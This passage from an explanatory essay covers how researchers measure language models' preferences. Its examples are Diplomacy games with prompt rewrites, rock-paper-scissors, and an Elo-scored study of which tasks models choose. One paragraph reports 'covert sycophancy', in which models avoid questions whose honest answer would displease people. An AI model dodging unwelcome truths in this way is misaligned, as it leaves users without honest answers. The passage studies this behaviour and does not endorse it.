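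Duffy and colleagues then rewrote the prompt three times, making it more aggressive each time. The share of hold orders fell to 45.8, then 40.8, then 24.1 per cent. With the last version, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine games out of ten instead of three.

The models probably gave many of the original hold orders because they lacked skill. The new prompts explained that holding usually wastes a turn and gave examples of better orders. Orders to move also succeeded more often afterwards, so the models seem to have learned something about how to play better. But the final prompt also told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", which sounds more like an instruction about what to want. Since the researchers changed the information and the attitude in the prompts together, the fall in hold orders can't show how much each contributed.

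Some hold orders may not have been the model's choice. When a model failed to answer in time or gave an invalid order, the software prompted it again and entered a hold if that failed too. Between 6 and 14 per cent of orders in the main comparison were invalid.

When players could negotiate by exchanging messages, OpenAI's o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without messages, its lead was 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. If they are right, its conquests are a poor measure of its ambition unless the observer knows which players it was friendly with.

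Greater skill can be mistaken for a stronger desire to win. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares people with language models in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The strongest models won more often than people because they noticed and exploited patterns in the opponent's moves much earlier. Someone who measured competitiveness by wins would conclude that these models wanted to win more than people did, when they may only have been better at the game.

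### Choosing a task and then doing it

A simpler way to study a model's preferences is to let it choose between two tasks and then make it do the one it chose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, so their results don't depend on whether a model feels anything.

This design resembles Samuelson's shopper more closely than a strategy game does, because no opponent affects what the model gets. From many such choices, the researchers gave each kind of task a score, $E$, on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. The probability of choosing task $i$ over task $j$ is

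$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_j - E_i)/400}}$$

This is the exponential rule for two options. When two tasks' ratings differ by 600 points, a model chooses the higher-rated one about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers also had to allow for the order of the options, because several models strongly favoured either the first or the second.

In one experiment, a model could choose to do a certain number of items or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when both kinds of task required equally long answers. A general preference for writing less therefore can't explain the difference, but a concern about accuracy could, since a model that expects to make mistakes in a long list of conversions would also choose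 the shorter list.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly preferred "leisure questions", which ask for the kind of reflective writing that models produce when they are free to write anything. But a language model wrote these questions, while the others came from Quora users. The same study found that models prefer well-written questions, so the preference for leisure questions may partly reflect the quality of their writing. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could be driving the preferences they found.

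Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such a question scored 310 points lower than an otherwise similar one, so a model choosing between the two would pick it only about 14 per cent of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because a model can avoid displeasing people by not answering them. Models might also avoid these questions because they find them harder to answer well.

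The study also tested whether models' preferences are free of cycles, as every method that describes an agent by fixed weights assumes. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent all three choices. Such cycles were rarer among more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate for questions. Some of the cycles came from models that mostly chose by an option's position. Without the models most biased towards position, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions, and for a set of occupational tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models.
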